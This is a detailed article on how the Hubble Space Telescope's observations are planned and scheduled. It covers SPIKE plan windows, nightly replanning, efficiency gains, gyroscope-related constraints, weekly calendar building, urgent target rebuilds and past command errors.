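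With so many extra visits, the assigned week was a poor guide to when an observation would run. Even if every visit in the 160-hour week was ready, visits making up half the observing time would have to move to other weeks. Miller says this level of oversubscription made it impossible to predict reliably when an observation would occur, and required a lot of rescheduling.

Planning fewer visits was no better. According to Giuliano, if SPIKE filled a week only to capacity, the weekly calendar was inefficient because SPSS did not have the right mix of visits to choose from. An efficient calendar needs visits that fit together, such as short ones to fill the time left between longer ones. SPIKE could ensure the right total time but could not determine whether the visits would fit together in a real sequence of orbits.

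### Giving each visit a range of dates

STScI's Project to Re-Engineer Space Telescope Observing (PRESTO) began to rebuild the long-range planning system in November 1993, according to Bullock, Martinez and Kinzel in *Observing with HST V*. The project's main change was to assign each visit a plan window instead of a week. STScI was phasing in the new method by the end of 1994, for use from Cycle 5 onward.

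SPIKE still first calculates a visit's constraint windows, the periods when physical and scientific constraints allow the observation. The plan window is the part of these periods in which STScI commits to making its best effort to schedule the visit. For example, if Hubble could observe a galaxy from February to June and again in October, the plan window might run from mid-March to mid-May. The astronomer can then prepare for data in the spring, while STScI can still choose the week.

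Plan windows for different visits can overlap, and Giuliano illustrates this with six observations over eight weeks. In week 4, the windows for observations 1, 2, 3 and 5 are open, so the weekly scheduler can choose among those four. If the scheduler leaves out observation 2, and its window continues into week 5, the long-range plan is still correct without any rescheduling. Under the old system, an observation left out of its assigned week always needed a new week.

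The weekly scheduler must also keep track of what it has already scheduled. If observation 1 ran in week 3, it is no longer a candidate in week 4, even if its window is still open.

This overlap gives the scheduler a wide choice without overfilling the plan as a whole. Suppose that Hubble carries out 40 visits a week, that 40 new plan windows open every week, and that each window lasts eight weeks. The total number of visits exactly matches what Hubble can do. If a visit is equally likely to run in any week of its window, one-eighth of each group runs each week. At the start of a week, the scheduler can then choose from:

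40 × (8 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) / 8 = 180 visits

Only five of these are in the last week of their windows and must run that week. With four-week windows, the same calculation gives 100 visits to choose from, ten of them in their last week. With fixed weeks and 100 percent oversubscription, there would be 80 visits for 40 places, and the 40 left over would need new dates. These numbers are invented and the real pool is less even, but they show why Miller calls the windows an "implicit oversubscription".

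Miller reports that, in STScI's initial studies, more than 95 percent of observations ran within their plan windows, even when the windows were as short as four weeks. Miller gives no corresponding percentage for the old system, which assigned each observation to a single week, and a four-week window is easier to meet. Plan windows improved on fixed weeks by letting STScI give astronomers dates that were usually right, though less precise.

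STScI normally used longer windows than the four weeks in those studies. Bullock and colleagues say most observations had a continuous eight-week window, but constraints could shorten it or divide it into several small windows within an eight-week period. STScI still uses windows of up to eight weeks for most visits, and the shortest last only half a day. Windows are usually short because the science or the telescope leaves few possible dates, so the weekly scheduler has little more freedom with them than under the old format.

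SPIKE chooses each plan window by balancing several goals. The window should be long, keep the target in view for as much of each orbit as possible, and use periods when a target near the pole of the orbit stays in view throughout. It should also avoid stray light and roll angles far from nominal. SPIKE must also spread the demand for observing time and other resources across the year.

One of these resources is the supply of visits that can "hide" the South Atlantic Anomaly, as Giuliano puts it. In these visits, the Earth blocks the target while Hubble crosses the anomaly, so the two interruptions overlap. A week with too few such visits would lose more observing time to the anomaly, even if it had plenty of visits overall.

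### Updating the plan every night

Astronomers and STScI staff change observing programs during the day, and SPIKE updates the long-range plan at night. Each week, other staff use the latest plan to build a calendar for the telescope to carry out three weeks later.

Updating the plan so often could easily have made it less stable. If SPIKE searched for the best plan from scratch every night, a change to one program might alter the dates of many others. Giuliano explains that SPIKE avoids this by using the previous plan as one of its inputs:

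new plan = f(observing programs, search criteria, previous plan)

The nightly run has four main steps:

1. SPIKE separates the visits that already have plan windows from those that do not.
2. It normally copies the existing windows into the new plan unchanged.
3. It takes each remaining visit and greedily chooses its best window, using criteria that the planners have set.
4. It uses a random search to adjust the demand for resources.

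The fourth step is needed because the third handles visits one at a time. For instance, if 30 new visits all have their best viewing conditions in October, the greedy step may give them all windows in that month. The random search can then move some of them to months with more room but slightly worse conditions.

Since SPIKE normally leaves existing windows unchanged, new visits have to fit around them. A visit that arrives late may therefore get a less suitable window than if SPIKE had planned all the visits together. When an astronomer relaxes a visit's constraints, SPIKE also normally keeps the old window, even if a better one becomes available, because the old one is still valid.

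SPIKE changes an existing window in two situations. The first is when visits are linked. Suppose visit B must follow visit A by 10 to 20 days, and A has an eight-week window. Nobody knows the right dates for B until A takes place. If Hubble carries out A on 3 May, SPIKE automatically adjusts B's window to fall between 13 and 23 May.

In the second situation, a visit's constraint windows change because the astronomer has revised the program or Hubble's operating rules have changed. SPIKE calculates the percentage of the plan window that is still inside the new constraint windows and compares it with a threshold. Giuliano does not give the threshold, so the table uses an assumed value of 60 percent. The visit in the example has a plan window from week 10 to week 17.

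| Weeks of the plan window still allowed | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 17 | 100% | SPIKE keeps the window |
| 10 to 15 | 75% | SPIKE trims the window to weeks 10 to 15 |
| 10 to 12 | 37.5% | SPIKE replans the visit, or leaves it without a window and flags it |

Below the threshold, SPIKE either replans the visit from scratch or writes no plan window and marks the visit's status in the new plan, depending on a setting the user has chosen. Automatic replanning saves work, but it may move the visit by several months before anyone has considered whether the change in its constraints was a mistake. Flagging the visit lets a person check first, but leaves the visit without dates in the meantime.

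The threshold lets small changes pass without disrupting the plan, but small changes can add up. SPIKE compares the new constraints with the previous plan's window, which it may already have trimmed. In the example, one change might cut the window from eight weeks to six, a second from six to four, and a third from four to three. The visit would keep 75, 67 and 75 percent of its window, staying above the threshold each time. Losing the same five weeks at once would have triggered replanning or a flag. Giuliano does not mention a safeguard against this.

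### When SPIKE cannot process a visit

Sometimes SPIKE cannot calculate a new result for a visit. Loading the visit may cause an error or crash, or the files SPIKE needs may not be ready. In both cases, SPIKE copies any existing plan window into the new plan and marks the visit so that someone can investigate.

This prevents a fault in one visit from halting the whole nightly run or silently removing the visit from the plan. But the window that SPIKE keeps may be out of date. Suppose an astronomer adds a roll requirement that rules out April, and the revised program then causes an error when SPIKE loads it. The plan would still show the old April window, with a mark beside it. The mark shows only that SPIKE could not process the visit, so a planner has to investigate the error to find out that April is now impossible. If nobody does so in time, staff may not discover the problem until they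 try to build the calendar for a week in April.

### Alternatives to plan windows

Giuliano compares plan windows with three other ways of organizing the work. The simplest would be to have no long-range plan and build each week's calendar from whatever visits were available. But astronomers would not know even roughly when their observations would happen, so they could not prepare for the data or coordinate with other telescopes. The scheduler might also use up the easy visits first, filling calendars for months until the remaining visits all needed the same scarce resources.

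STScI could instead have scheduled the whole cycle in detail in advance, which would in principle have given astronomers exact dates. However, changing one observation would have meant rescheduling the entire cycle, and most programs did change. There would also have been too many possible combinations for the software to find a good schedule. TRW's original plan for SPSS had run into the same problem in the 1980s.

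The third alternative was to keep assigning visits to fixed weeks, as STScI had done for the first four cycles. Giuliano argues that this could have worked only if the long-range planner had modeled enough of the weekly scheduler's constraints to give each week the right mixture of visits. SPIKE would then have needed much of the detail its developers had left out to make long-range planning manageable. Even with that detail, it could not have predicted which astronomers would change their programs.

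With plan windows, SPIKE doesn't have to make such predictions. It only has to make sure that enough suitable visits are open each week, and SPSS and its operators can decide which ones fit together. STScI still divides the work this way. Reid describes a long-range plan that now gives most Hubble observations windows over the next 12 to 18 months, before staff build the weekly schedules.

### Rising efficiency

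Hubble became much more productive during the same years. STScI measured this as observing efficiency, roughly the share of available hours the telescope spends on observations. Even a perfect schedule could not normally reach 100 percent, because Hubble loses time when the Earth blocks its view and when it passes through the South Atlantic Anomaly.

The table's 1993–94 figure comes from Downes, Lucas and colleagues (1994), in *Observing with HST II*. The other figures come from NASA's *Hubble Achieves Milestone*, a 1996 release about the telescope's 100,000th exposure.

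| Period | Observing efficiency |
|---|---|
| Forecast before launch | 35% |
| October 1992 | 38% |
| Year to about May 1994 | well over 40% |
| 1995 | 47% |
| January to April 1996 | 52% |
| Eight weeks to June 1996 | 55% |

Peg Stanley, the head of PRESTO, told NASA that Hubble was producing more than one and a half times the science that STScI originally expected. This matches the rise from 35 to 55 percent if science is proportional to observing time. The gain lasted. In 2000, *Impact of observing constraints and unplanned events on observatory efficiency*, by Workman, Kinzel and colleagues, reported that weekly schedules were consistently more than 50 percent efficient.

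Giuliano writes that dividing the work between long-range plan windows and weekly scheduling helped Hubble exceed 50 percent efficiency. Estimates before launch had put the maximum at 35 percent. But part of the increase came before STScI used plan windows. By the spring of 1994, when planners were still assigning visits to single weeks, efficiency was well over 40 percent.

A change on the spacecraft probably explains some of that early gain. Until July 1993 Hubble stored its science data on one tape recorder. According to NASA, it would have held only 10 to 14 images from the Wide Field and Planetary Camera 2, the main camera installed that December. Hubble had to stop observing every few orbits to send the data to the ground. That July, controllers began using a second recorder, which reduced these interruptions.

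Several other changes coincided with plan windows. NASA credits software introduced in 1995 with enabling astronomers to collect more data in each orbit. NASA does not name the software, but the description fits RPS2, which showed astronomers how their exposures would fill each orbit. According to an earlier abstract, also titled *Observing with HST III*, STScI began to award time in whole orbits for Cycle 5 and simplified the form for Phase II programs so that astronomers needed fewer special requirements. Awarding whole orbits probably encouraged astronomers to fill them, and fewer requirements would have made visits easier to schedule.

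Efficiency also depends on what the telescope is observing. It reached 74 percent in December 1995, when Hubble spent ten days almost continuously photographing one small patch of sky, the Hubble Deep Field. NASA says the science team and PRESTO's planners worked together to find the best time and conditions for these observations. Few ordinary programs could have been as efficient, however well they were planned.

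Workman and colleagues attribute the long-term improvement to more than 14 years of work by the staff responsible for the ground system, spacecraft, instruments and user support. *The Planning and Scheduling of HST* (Taylor, Chance and colleagues, 2002) also credits a wide range of changes, including new software, procedures and networks. These accounts do not separate the effect of plan windows from the effects of other factors.

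The planners who introduced plan windows wrote in *Observing with HST III* that the new method would make the plan stable while retaining the efficiency of the existing schedule. Giuliano acknowledges that fixed weeks could also produce efficient calendars if planners heavily oversubscribed them. With plan windows, STScI could keep the calendars full while moving fewer visits to new dates.

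## How planners keep the long-range plan current

SPIKE updates the plan every night with the latest observing programs, but when two programs need the same dates, the people in the long-range planning group at STScI decide which one should wait. Adler, then one of the group's three members, described its routine in about 2019 in *Science Planning and Scheduling in the Multi-Mission Era*. The group built a new plan at the start of each cycle and adjusted it every day.

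### Building the plan for a new cycle

Planners start once astronomers have submitted their Phase II programs. They find the possible windows for each visit, then combine the windows into a plan and improve it over several rounds. Reid says the work usually takes at least ten weeks from the day STScI notifies the successful astronomers.

The plans Adler describes held 2,000 to 2,500 visits of one to five orbits each. They covered about 18 months, although a cycle lasts about a year. The extra months gave the telescope something to observe while STScI moved from one cycle's programs to the next.

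Most visits need no particular date or orientation, so planners can choose from many weeks. The harder problem is that many programs compete for the same weeks, because astronomers' favourite targets are close together in the sky. Reid's map of the programs chosen for Cycle 33, which began in November 2025, has dense clusters well away from the plane of the Milky Way, where several large programs tend to study the same fields of distant galaxies. Other parts of the sky have few targets, so there may be too little to observe at other times of year. Reid concludes that some programs will inevitably wait a year or more. A better search algorithm could not prevent this, because the programs need more time than the busy weeks contain.

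Planners also leave room for observations that nobody has proposed yet. Reid gives the example of Webb's Cycle 4 plan, in which planners generally aimed to fill 80 percent of the available time and keep the rest for additions during the year. Reid gives no target for Hubble.

### Changes during the year

New programs keep arriving after the cycle has begun. Some use time that STScI's director awards outside the annual competition, and others come from mid-cycle calls for proposals. According to Strolger and colleagues, the committees for two X-ray telescopes, Chandra and XMM-Newton, and for the US National Radio Astronomy Observatory also award Hubble time for joint projects. If an astronomer can wait more than 21 days, planners can add the observation through the normal process. For a more urgent request, staff usually have to change a weekly calendar they are already building.

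Other visits return to the plan because they failed in orbit, for example when Hubble could not lock on to a guide star. STScI tells the astronomer, who can request a repeat by filing a Hubble Observation Problem Report. The Telescope Time Review Board considers the request, and Reid says it generally recommends a repeat unless the astronomer's team caused the failure, for instance by giving the wrong coordinates, or the program is more than 90 percent complete.

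Planners must then find new dates for the visit. Putting it into the current week or the next takes as much work as adding an urgent new target, so they do this only for a compelling scientific reason. Otherwise the astronomer may have a long wait, though loosening the visit's constraints can shorten it.

Reid says a few percent of observations fail, while STScI's *HST Overview and Status* (2026) gives a typical success rate of about 90 percent. The success rate can vary with the condition of the hardware. Watkins and Roman-Duval (2026), in *Fall 2025 Meeting of Hubble Space Telescope Users Committee (STUC)*, report that it had recovered to over 90 percent after one of the fine guidance sensors stalled more often than usual in early 2025. Adler's figures imply roughly 30 visits a week. At that pace, planners would get back about one visit a week if 3 percent failed and three if 10 percent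 did.

A spacecraft fault can force planners to reschedule many observations at once. When Hubble detects a serious problem, it enters safe mode, a protective state in which it stops observing. According to Spaceflight Now, a faulty gyroscope put it into safe mode on 24 May 2024, and engineers expected to resume observations around the middle of June. Planners were then scheduling about 85 orbits a week, so a three-week halt would mean losing about 250 orbits of observations.

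Plan windows reduce this loss. If a visit's window runs until August, a halt in June may not affect it. A visit whose window closes during the halt needs new dates, but if it was timed for a unique event, the observation can no longer be made. Adler says that after a fault, the long-range planners set observing priorities and help get the telescope working again as soon as possible.

Workman and colleagues, who worked on Hubble's planning, distinguished the telescope's known limitations from faults and urgent new observations. Known limitations reduce efficiency but have little effect on the plan's stability, because planners can allow for them in advance. Faults and urgent new observations reduce both efficiency and stability.

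### Deciding which observation goes first

Some observations have to happen at a particular time, such as watching a planet cross in front of its star or observing Jupiter while the Juno spacecraft makes a close pass. Adler says astronomers' interest in timed events had increased the share of Hubble's time with tight constraints. When these observations might conflict, the planners work out how to separate them and consult STScI's Hubble Mission Office if they need a decision on priority.

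Suppose two visits need Hubble on the evening of 12 May. One is for a planet that crosses its star every ten days, and the other is for a Juno pass. The planners can move the first visit to 22 May, if its other constraints allow, without losing either observation. But if the planet takes three years to circle its star, moving the visit would delay it by three years. The planners would then need to know which observation matters more, and they could ask the Mission Office.

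Adler describes resolving these collisions as the planners' job, but does not say whether SPIKE flags them or the planners spot them in the plan. Some conflicts go above the planners. Strolger and colleagues write that when urgent follow-up of a gravitational-wave source clashes with another timed observation, STScI decides case by case, and its director has the authority to settle the matter.

Planners cannot resolve every scheduling conflict early because Hubble's position is hard to predict. According to STScI's *Reduced Gyro Mode Tips and Resources*, observations that need an exact time cannot be scheduled more than about ten weeks ahead.

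Astronomers whose visits are late in the plan often ask for earlier dates. Reid calls granting such a request "less than a zero-sum game", because it displaces programs already in the plan and makes the schedule less efficient. For example, moving a five-orbit visit from November to May might push out a three-orbit visit and a two-orbit visit. If Hubble cannot see one of their targets in November, that visit has to move to some other month, and part of the gap in November remains empty. STScI therefore considers these requests only for a compelling scientific reason.

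Planners may fill a gap in a coming week's calendar with a visit from later in the plan. The astronomer gets data sooner, and no other program has to move.

STScI also limits how long a program can run. According to STScI's *HST New and Important Features*, a Cycle 34 program should take at most two cycles more than its astronomers requested, as long as the telescope is operating normally. If they requested one cycle, the program would have three.

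### How many people do the work

In *Managing Hubble Science* (Berger 2007), Ken Sembach, then head of the Hubble Mission Office, said that building Hubble's schedule was a full-time job for 15 people. That figure probably covers the weekly calendars as well as the long-range plan. Adler later named three long-range planners, six people who built the weekly calendars, and two software developers who supported them.

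In October 2025 Reid listed seven long-range planners, nine weekly schedulers and eight support staff, counting one person in two of the groups. These staff serve Hubble, Webb and the Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope. The three planners in 2019 also spent some of their time preparing tools for Webb. The lists do not show how each person's time is divided, so the increase from three planners to seven does not mean that more people now plan Hubble's observations.

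STScI says Hubble's budget has stayed flat for 15 years while inflation has cut its spending power by about 40 percent, and that staff are looking for more ways to automate operations.

### More observing around the South Atlantic Anomaly

In 2009, just after astronauts serviced Hubble for the last time, the planning group changed the planning process to make better use of observations that could be scheduled through the South Atlantic Anomaly. Adler says this added three or four orbits of science a week, or up to 200 orbits (300 hours) a year.

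Hubble crosses the anomaly on seven or eight of its about 15 orbits each day. Visits whose targets are behind the Earth during the crossing can make good use of these orbits, but others cannot use them at all. For example, according to STScI's 2026 advice on short filler observations, those that use the ultraviolet detectors in STIS need orbits free of the anomaly, whatever the length of the visit.

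Planners can therefore waste either kind of orbit. Suppose week 20 has four orbits that only visits of the first kind could fill, but no such visits have windows that include that week. Week 26 has four more of these visits than it can use. Hubble would leave four orbits unused in week 20, even though every visit in the plan had valid dates. If planners shifted the windows of four one-orbit visits from week 26 to week 20, Hubble could use those orbits and would still have enough suitable visits in week 26.

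This example is invented, and Adler does not explain exactly what the group changed. Giuliano describes SPIKE as already balancing the supply of these visits across the year by 1998, so the group was improving an existing practice. The earlier plans had not broken any constraints or sent the telescope anything it could not do, but people who knew the process saw that it could produce more.

The gain of four orbits a week is about 5 percent of the 80 that Hubble would otherwise complete. Adler says the gain had lasted until the time of writing, but does not explain how the group measured it. A simple comparison of the weeks before and after the change would have been misleading, because astronauts installed two new instruments and replaced all six gyroscopes during the same servicing mission.

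### Operating with two gyroscopes

Changes to the telescope can make a good plan unusable even after astronomers and planners have agreed on it. Hubble originally used three gyroscopes at a time to control its pointing. On 28 August 2005, controllers turned one off to make the remaining gyroscopes last longer.

The *HST Two-Gyro Handbook* (Sembach 2005) explains how operating with two gyroscopes reduced Hubble's choice of targets. The telescope had to stay at least 60 degrees from the Sun instead of 50. It also lost a large region of sky ahead of the Sun, where it could not reliably correct its pointing and lock on to guide stars. Most targets were therefore available only after the Sun had passed them. Hubble could reach about half the sky at any moment, compared with more than 90 percent before.

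For a target on the Sun's path, the old limit ruled out about 100 days a year and the new one about 120. The loss of the region ahead of the Sun ruled out many more. Observations that needed an orientation Hubble could reach only on the newly excluded days became impossible.

SPIKE's suitability functions had to change, although Sembach does not describe changes to its code. The Sun constraint had to be 0 on more dates, and SPIKE had to exclude the region ahead of the Sun as well. SPIKE could then multiply the constraints as before to find the remaining dates for each visit. If no dates remained, SPIKE could not determine what the astronomer should give up.

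The scheduling group tested the effect of observing with two gyroscopes by building a trial long-range plan from the Cycle 13 programs. Astronomers had designed all the programs for three gyroscopes, so the group changed some of the constraints to make them workable with two. It expected to schedule 71 to 73 orbits a week, down from about 80. Sembach calls the result an approximation, since astronomers who knew about the new limits would design their programs differently.

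### Operating with one

The 2009 servicing mission gave Hubble six new gyroscopes, but by 2024 three had failed and a fourth was unreliable. In June 2024 NASA switched to reduced gyro mode, in which Hubble uses one gyroscope and keeps the other working one in reserve. Spaceflight Now reports that using both would have been more efficient, but engineers preferred to save one.

The change hardly affected the quality of the data, because Hubble had already been using a single gyroscope during science exposures since 2021. It mainly affected when Hubble could observe. Hubble's star trackers point well away from the main telescope, and STScI explains that Hubble can acquire a target only when the target is in view and neither the Earth nor the Moon is blocking the trackers. As a result, Hubble can now reach only about half the sky at any moment.

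The same requirement limits the available roll angles, which can leave only one usable guide star. *How Single-Star Guiding affects HST's Pointing Stability* (2025) explains that the gyroscope then has to keep the telescope from rolling, which it does less well than a second guide star would. The image can therefore rotate slowly during a long exposure.

STScI updated the Visit Planner, the part of APT that shows astronomers their possible observing dates, to include the new viewing geometry. STScI's advice to astronomers does not describe the changes to SPIKE, but SPIKE's constraint windows had to reflect the new limits too. Otherwise, SPIKE would have continued to offer dates that Hubble could no longer use.

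STScI also changed how visits fit into orbits. The time available to observe a target varies from one orbit to another, and Hubble now spends more of that time turning and finding guide stars. STScI used to plan most visits to fit the best 30 percent of orbits. It now asks astronomers to make visits short enough to fit 70 percent of orbits.

Suppose a target is available for at least 52 minutes in the best 30 percent of orbits, at least 48 minutes in the best 70 percent, and at least 43 minutes in all of them. An astronomer who gives up four minutes of observing time per orbit more than doubles the number of orbits in which the visit could run. The 70 percent figure is a default, and the program coordinator may raise it to 100 percent if the visit would otherwise be too hard to schedule. In the example, that would remove another five minutes per orbit.

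People did much of the remaining work. In STScI's *Hubble Transition to Reduced Gyro Mode* (2024), staff said they expected most active programs to remain feasible and would start contacting astronomers the following week about any needed revisions. If the Visit Planner showed no opportunities, the astronomer had to relax a constraint or lose the observation.

Coronagraphy, in which an astronomer blocks the light of a bright star to see faint material around it, was especially difficult to schedule. Observers often wanted several visits at different roll angles and one visit to a comparison star, all in consecutive orbits. STScI's *2.1 Impacts of Reduced Gyro Mode on Planning Observations* suggests giving each visit its own comparison visit instead. Planners can then place several short pairs on separate dates rather than find one long period that suits them all, but Hubble has to use more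 orbits for comparison stars.

STScI extended the planning period to 24 months to give visits more chances to be scheduled. It warned astronomers that their windows might fall after the end of the cycle, and that windows already inside the cycle might move to later dates.

The table compares the expected and actual effects of losing gyroscopes. Sembach gives the 2005 estimate, and Spaceflight Now reports NASA's forecast from June 2024. The later figures come from STScI's *Meeting of Hubble's Space Telescope Users Committee (STUC)* and its 2026 overview.

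| Estimate or result | Orbits a week with three gyroscopes | Orbits a week with fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 trial plan, two gyroscopes | about 80 | 71 to 73 |
| June 2024 forecast, one gyroscope | about 85 | about 74 |
| Late 2024 result, one gyroscope | not given | more than 70 |
| 2026 average, one gyroscope | 84 | 83 |

By 2026 Hubble was doing much better than NASA had forecast. It had recovered less fully than the count of orbits suggests, because astronomers had shortened many of their observations to fit. Scheduling efficiency, which accounts for observing time, fell from 53–58 percent to 50–55 percent. Some astronomers also had to wait longer or change what they observed, which the averages don't show.

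In 2026, STScI told STIS users that it was still working to improve efficiency under the new constraints. It encouraged them to choose targets more than 60 degrees north of the celestial equator where possible, because the constraints affected these targets least.

### Hubble in late 2026

According to STScI's 2026 overview, Hubble has not entered safe mode since June 2024, and all four of its main instruments are working. STScI estimates a 90 percent chance that at least one gyroscope will be working in 2030.

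Hubble's falling orbit is a more pressing problem. In June 2024 NASA expected the telescope to stay in orbit until at least 2035, but STScI now predicts that it will re-enter the atmosphere in mid-2033. On 29 October 2026 NASA (2026) asked companies how they could service it in space. *NASA asks industry for ideas about saving Hubble Space Telescope* (Howell, 2026) reported a few days later that Hubble was healthy but that atmospheric drag was still pulling it down. Unless a mission raises its orbit, Hubble will move through thicker air, which is likely to make its position even harder for planners to predict.

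## Building and checking the weekly schedule

SPIKE leaves the exact timing of observations to the weekly calendar, which staff build late enough to have a much better forecast of Hubble's position. Each calendar starts at 00:00 Universal Time on a Monday, which is Sunday evening in Baltimore. Strolger and colleagues set out the routine as it stood in 2020:

| Days before the start | Work |
|---|---|
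| 12 (Wednesday) | Staff collect suitable visits from the long-range plan |
| 11 and 10 (Thursday and Friday) | Calendar builders arrange the visits in SPSS and generate a first version of the commands |
| 7 (Monday) | Staff request contacts with the relay satellites and adjust the calendar if necessary |
| 6 to 4 (Tuesday to Thursday) | Staff merge in the spacecraft's own commands and generate the command loads |
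| 4 and 3 (Thursday and Friday) | Goddard checks the loads and prepares them for transmission |
| 1 (Sunday evening) | Hubble begins the schedule |

STScI starts work on the following week's calendar while Goddard is still checking this one.

Other accounts give different lead times. Adler says the calendar builders begin 11 days ahead and Reid says 10, but both figures refer to the same Thursday. In *How Is HST Scheduled?*, STScI says they begin three weeks ahead and that the loads go to Goddard about five days before the schedule starts. Giuliano also gave three weeks in 1998, so the longer figure may describe an older routine.

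### What each stage can reveal

In 2020 the calendar builders normally scheduled 80 to 84 orbits of regular observations and 10 to 15 "snapshots", short observations that fill gaps. Putting the visits in order can expose problems that the long-range plan didn't show. For example, two visits may both be possible in week 20, but only during the same three orbits on Tuesday.

Requests for relay contacts can expose another kind of problem, because SPIKE can limit the total contact time that a week's visits need but cannot determine whether a satellite will be free at a particular moment. Hubble has about two contact opportunities per orbit, or roughly 210 a week, and typically uses 100 to 120.

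When staff generate the commands, they turn each visit into a series of instructions to particular devices. SPIKE does not represent operations in that much detail, so conflicts between instructions can first appear at this stage. For example, an instruction may move a camera's shutter while the camera is still reading out an image.

Goddard then verifies the finished loads. Strolger and colleagues do not list the individual checks, but Goddard's staff work with the instructions that Hubble will receive, while SPIKE works only with the visits that those instructions carry out.

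### Keeping the telescope busy or meeting deadlines

Calendar builders try to leave little idle time, but this can conflict with the need to place visits that can run only at certain times. Suppose Hubble is free at 9:00. Visit X could start immediately and would last until 10:40, while visit Y must start between 9:30 and 10:00. If the builders start X at 9:00, they leave no idle time but miss Y's only opportunity. If they schedule Y first, they leave a gap of at least half an hour before it, which X is too long to fill.

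Muscettola and Smith measured this trade-off in the early 1990s with their test system, HSTS. It was separate from SPIKE and produced detailed short-term schedules, the job that SPSS and its operators did for the real telescope. Muscettola and Smith compared three rules on a set of one-day problems:

- **Least idle time:** HSTS works forward through the day. At each step it chooses the observation that can begin soonest, allowing for the time Hubble needs to prepare and for the target to come into view.
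- **Most constrained first:** HSTS places the observation with the tightest limits on its start time, then the next tightest, wherever they fall in the day.
- **Combination:** HSTS counts the start times still open to each unscheduled observation. If some have far fewer than others, it places the most constrained first. If the numbers are similar, it minimizes idle time.

| Rule | Constrained observations scheduled | Telescope use |
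|---|---|---|
| Least idle time | 72% | 21.59% |
| Most constrained first | 93% | 17.20% |
| Combination | 93% | 20.54% |

Placing the most constrained observations first saved many that would otherwise have missed their observing windows, but it cut telescope use by about a fifth. The combination saved as many and recovered about three-quarters of the lost time.

Muscettola and Smith presented these results as a demonstration and did not recommend the combination as a final solution. HSTS ignored priorities, for instance. They also noted that the second rule was "quite close" to the one STScI was then using, which suggests that the real schedules might have had similar room for improvement.

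In another test, HSTS took just over two and a half hours to schedule 50 observations covering nearly 53 hours of telescope time. It allowed for the main constraints on Hubble's operation, including data communication. However, the astronomers' programs each contained only one observation and set no time constraints, so the test was easier than scheduling a real week.

STScI's current practice also combines the two aims. According to Reid, the schedulers allow for time-critical observations and favour visits whose plan windows are about to close, especially those left from earlier cycles. They then fill as much of the remaining time as possible with visits from later in the plan and with snapshots.

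### Getting the commands to Hubble

Goddard has to check the loads and also send them to Hubble in time. *Automation of Hubble Space Telescope Mission Operations*, by Burley, Gouler and colleagues, describes how controllers did this before June 2011. They sent stored commands about four times a day and usually had three or four opportunities to send each load. The first opportunity to send a load to the computer that runs the instruments, which has little memory, came only about three and a half hours before the deadline. If controllers missed the deadline, Hubble went into safe mode.

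The controllers also calculated which recorded data to send down and when, watched the guide-star acquisitions, and monitored more than 3,900 telemetry values. They had to follow changes in the relay schedule, because Hubble sometimes lost a contact to a more urgent mission at short notice.

Software took over these routine tasks in 2011. For eight months beforehand, controllers stayed on duty around the clock while it ran, ready to take control if it failed. Engineers also found a way to store instrument commands in another onboard computer until they were needed, which extended the window for sending them to about 24 hours. If a load of commands has not been sent five and a half hours before its deadline, the software alerts the staff on call, who can come in and send it.

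People still deal with faults, carry out unusual commands and revise the rules that trigger alerts, and STScI staff still build the calendars. In the first year of automation, only about 0.1 percent of observations lost any data between the telescope and the ground, and the missing part was usually too small to affect the science.

### Rebuilding a schedule for an urgent target

An observation needed within 21 days usually disrupts the weekly routine, because the last visit in a schedule runs about 18 days after staff begin building it.

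Staff can rarely just swap one visit for another. If the new target is in a different part of the sky, for example, Hubble might need longer turns before and after it, and the neighbouring visits might no longer fit. STScI staff therefore rebuild the schedule, trying to protect other time-critical observations and waste as little time as possible. If Hubble is already carrying out the old schedule, Goddard staff interrupt that schedule and send the replacement.

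Some of the most urgent requests are to observe kilonovae, the brief explosions that can follow the merger of two neutron stars. Strolger and colleagues wrote their guide for astronomers hoping to observe one within about two days of the detection of the merger's gravitational waves. They estimated that STScI and Goddard would need at least 24 hours, and more likely 36, to start the observation after receiving the detailed program.

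Astronomers have to do much of the work before the event. The guide tells them to prepare several versions of the observing program and to decide what evidence would justify using the program. They may use their orbits on an ordinary supernova if they act too soon, but the kilonova may fade if they wait too long. They should also warn the program coordinator that a request may be coming, since both STScI and Goddard normally work office hours, five days a week.

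Astronomers usually want several follow-up visits. The guide tells them to describe the intervals in a comment box instead of entering them as formal timing constraints, and to allow some leeway, such as 12 hours after the first visit, give or take three. This gives the schedulers a better idea of how far they can move each visit, and lets them keep the later visits on track if one fails. For these requests, the schedulers therefore work from a written note instead of a suitability function.

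The need for speed also limits the choice of instruments. For observations within two days, STScI in 2020 did not offer the detectors that require bright-object checks.

Reid reports that in 2025 Hubble began observing AT2025ulz, a possible kilonova, just under the estimated 24 hours after astronomers made their request. Their program was nearly ready to send, and relay contacts were available at the right times. Schedulers and instrument teams often have to work around the clock on such rebuilds, so STScI limits how many it will do.

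### Errors that reached the telescope

STScI's monthly reports from the mid-1990s describe several errors that got through every check on the ground. One of the best-documented errors affected the Wide Field and Planetary Camera 2 on 3 August 1994. Staff had written a new calibration command that moved the camera's shutter while the previous image was still being sent out. An operating rule already prohibited this because it could cause data loss.

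The movement delayed the camera's next readout by a minute, so when Hubble's computer stopped the transfer on schedule, only about two seconds of data had come through. The data system then disabled its connection to the camera. STScI found that nobody had reviewed the special commands before their first use on the telescope.

The same calibration contained a second mistake. Someone changing its entry in the SPSS database had accidentally deleted other information, so the exposures reverted to the settings for observing the sky instead of using the intended lamp inside the camera.

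Hubble's onboard software detected the failed transfer and issued an error message. Controllers restored the connection on their second attempt, more than 13 hours later. The faulty command was due to run again two days after the first failure, so they prepared a procedure to restore the connection afterwards, which worked. STScI also found that operations staff had failed to report an error message that was not on the list of harmless ones.

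STScI's *Monthly Observatory Report* for August 1994 lists two other errors. Hubble observed the star cluster NGC 6397 at the wrong roll angle because of "a scheduling problem". STScI does not say whether the problem arose in the long-range plan, the weekly calendar or the commands. In the other case, a calibration lamp did not turn on because the observing program, though valid in form, specified an aperture instead of the lamp for each exposure.

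Until July 1994, the commands for the Goddard High Resolution Spectrograph set the coordinates of moving targets to zero, according to STScI's *Monthly Observatory Report*, so the spectrograph applied the wrong correction for the Doppler shift, the change in wavelength caused by motion. In May 1995, SPSS allowed too little time between two small movements of the telescope (STScI 1995). The command for the second movement arrived before Hubble had finished the first, so Hubble rejected it. Staff filed a problem report against SPSS to have the timing calculation examined.

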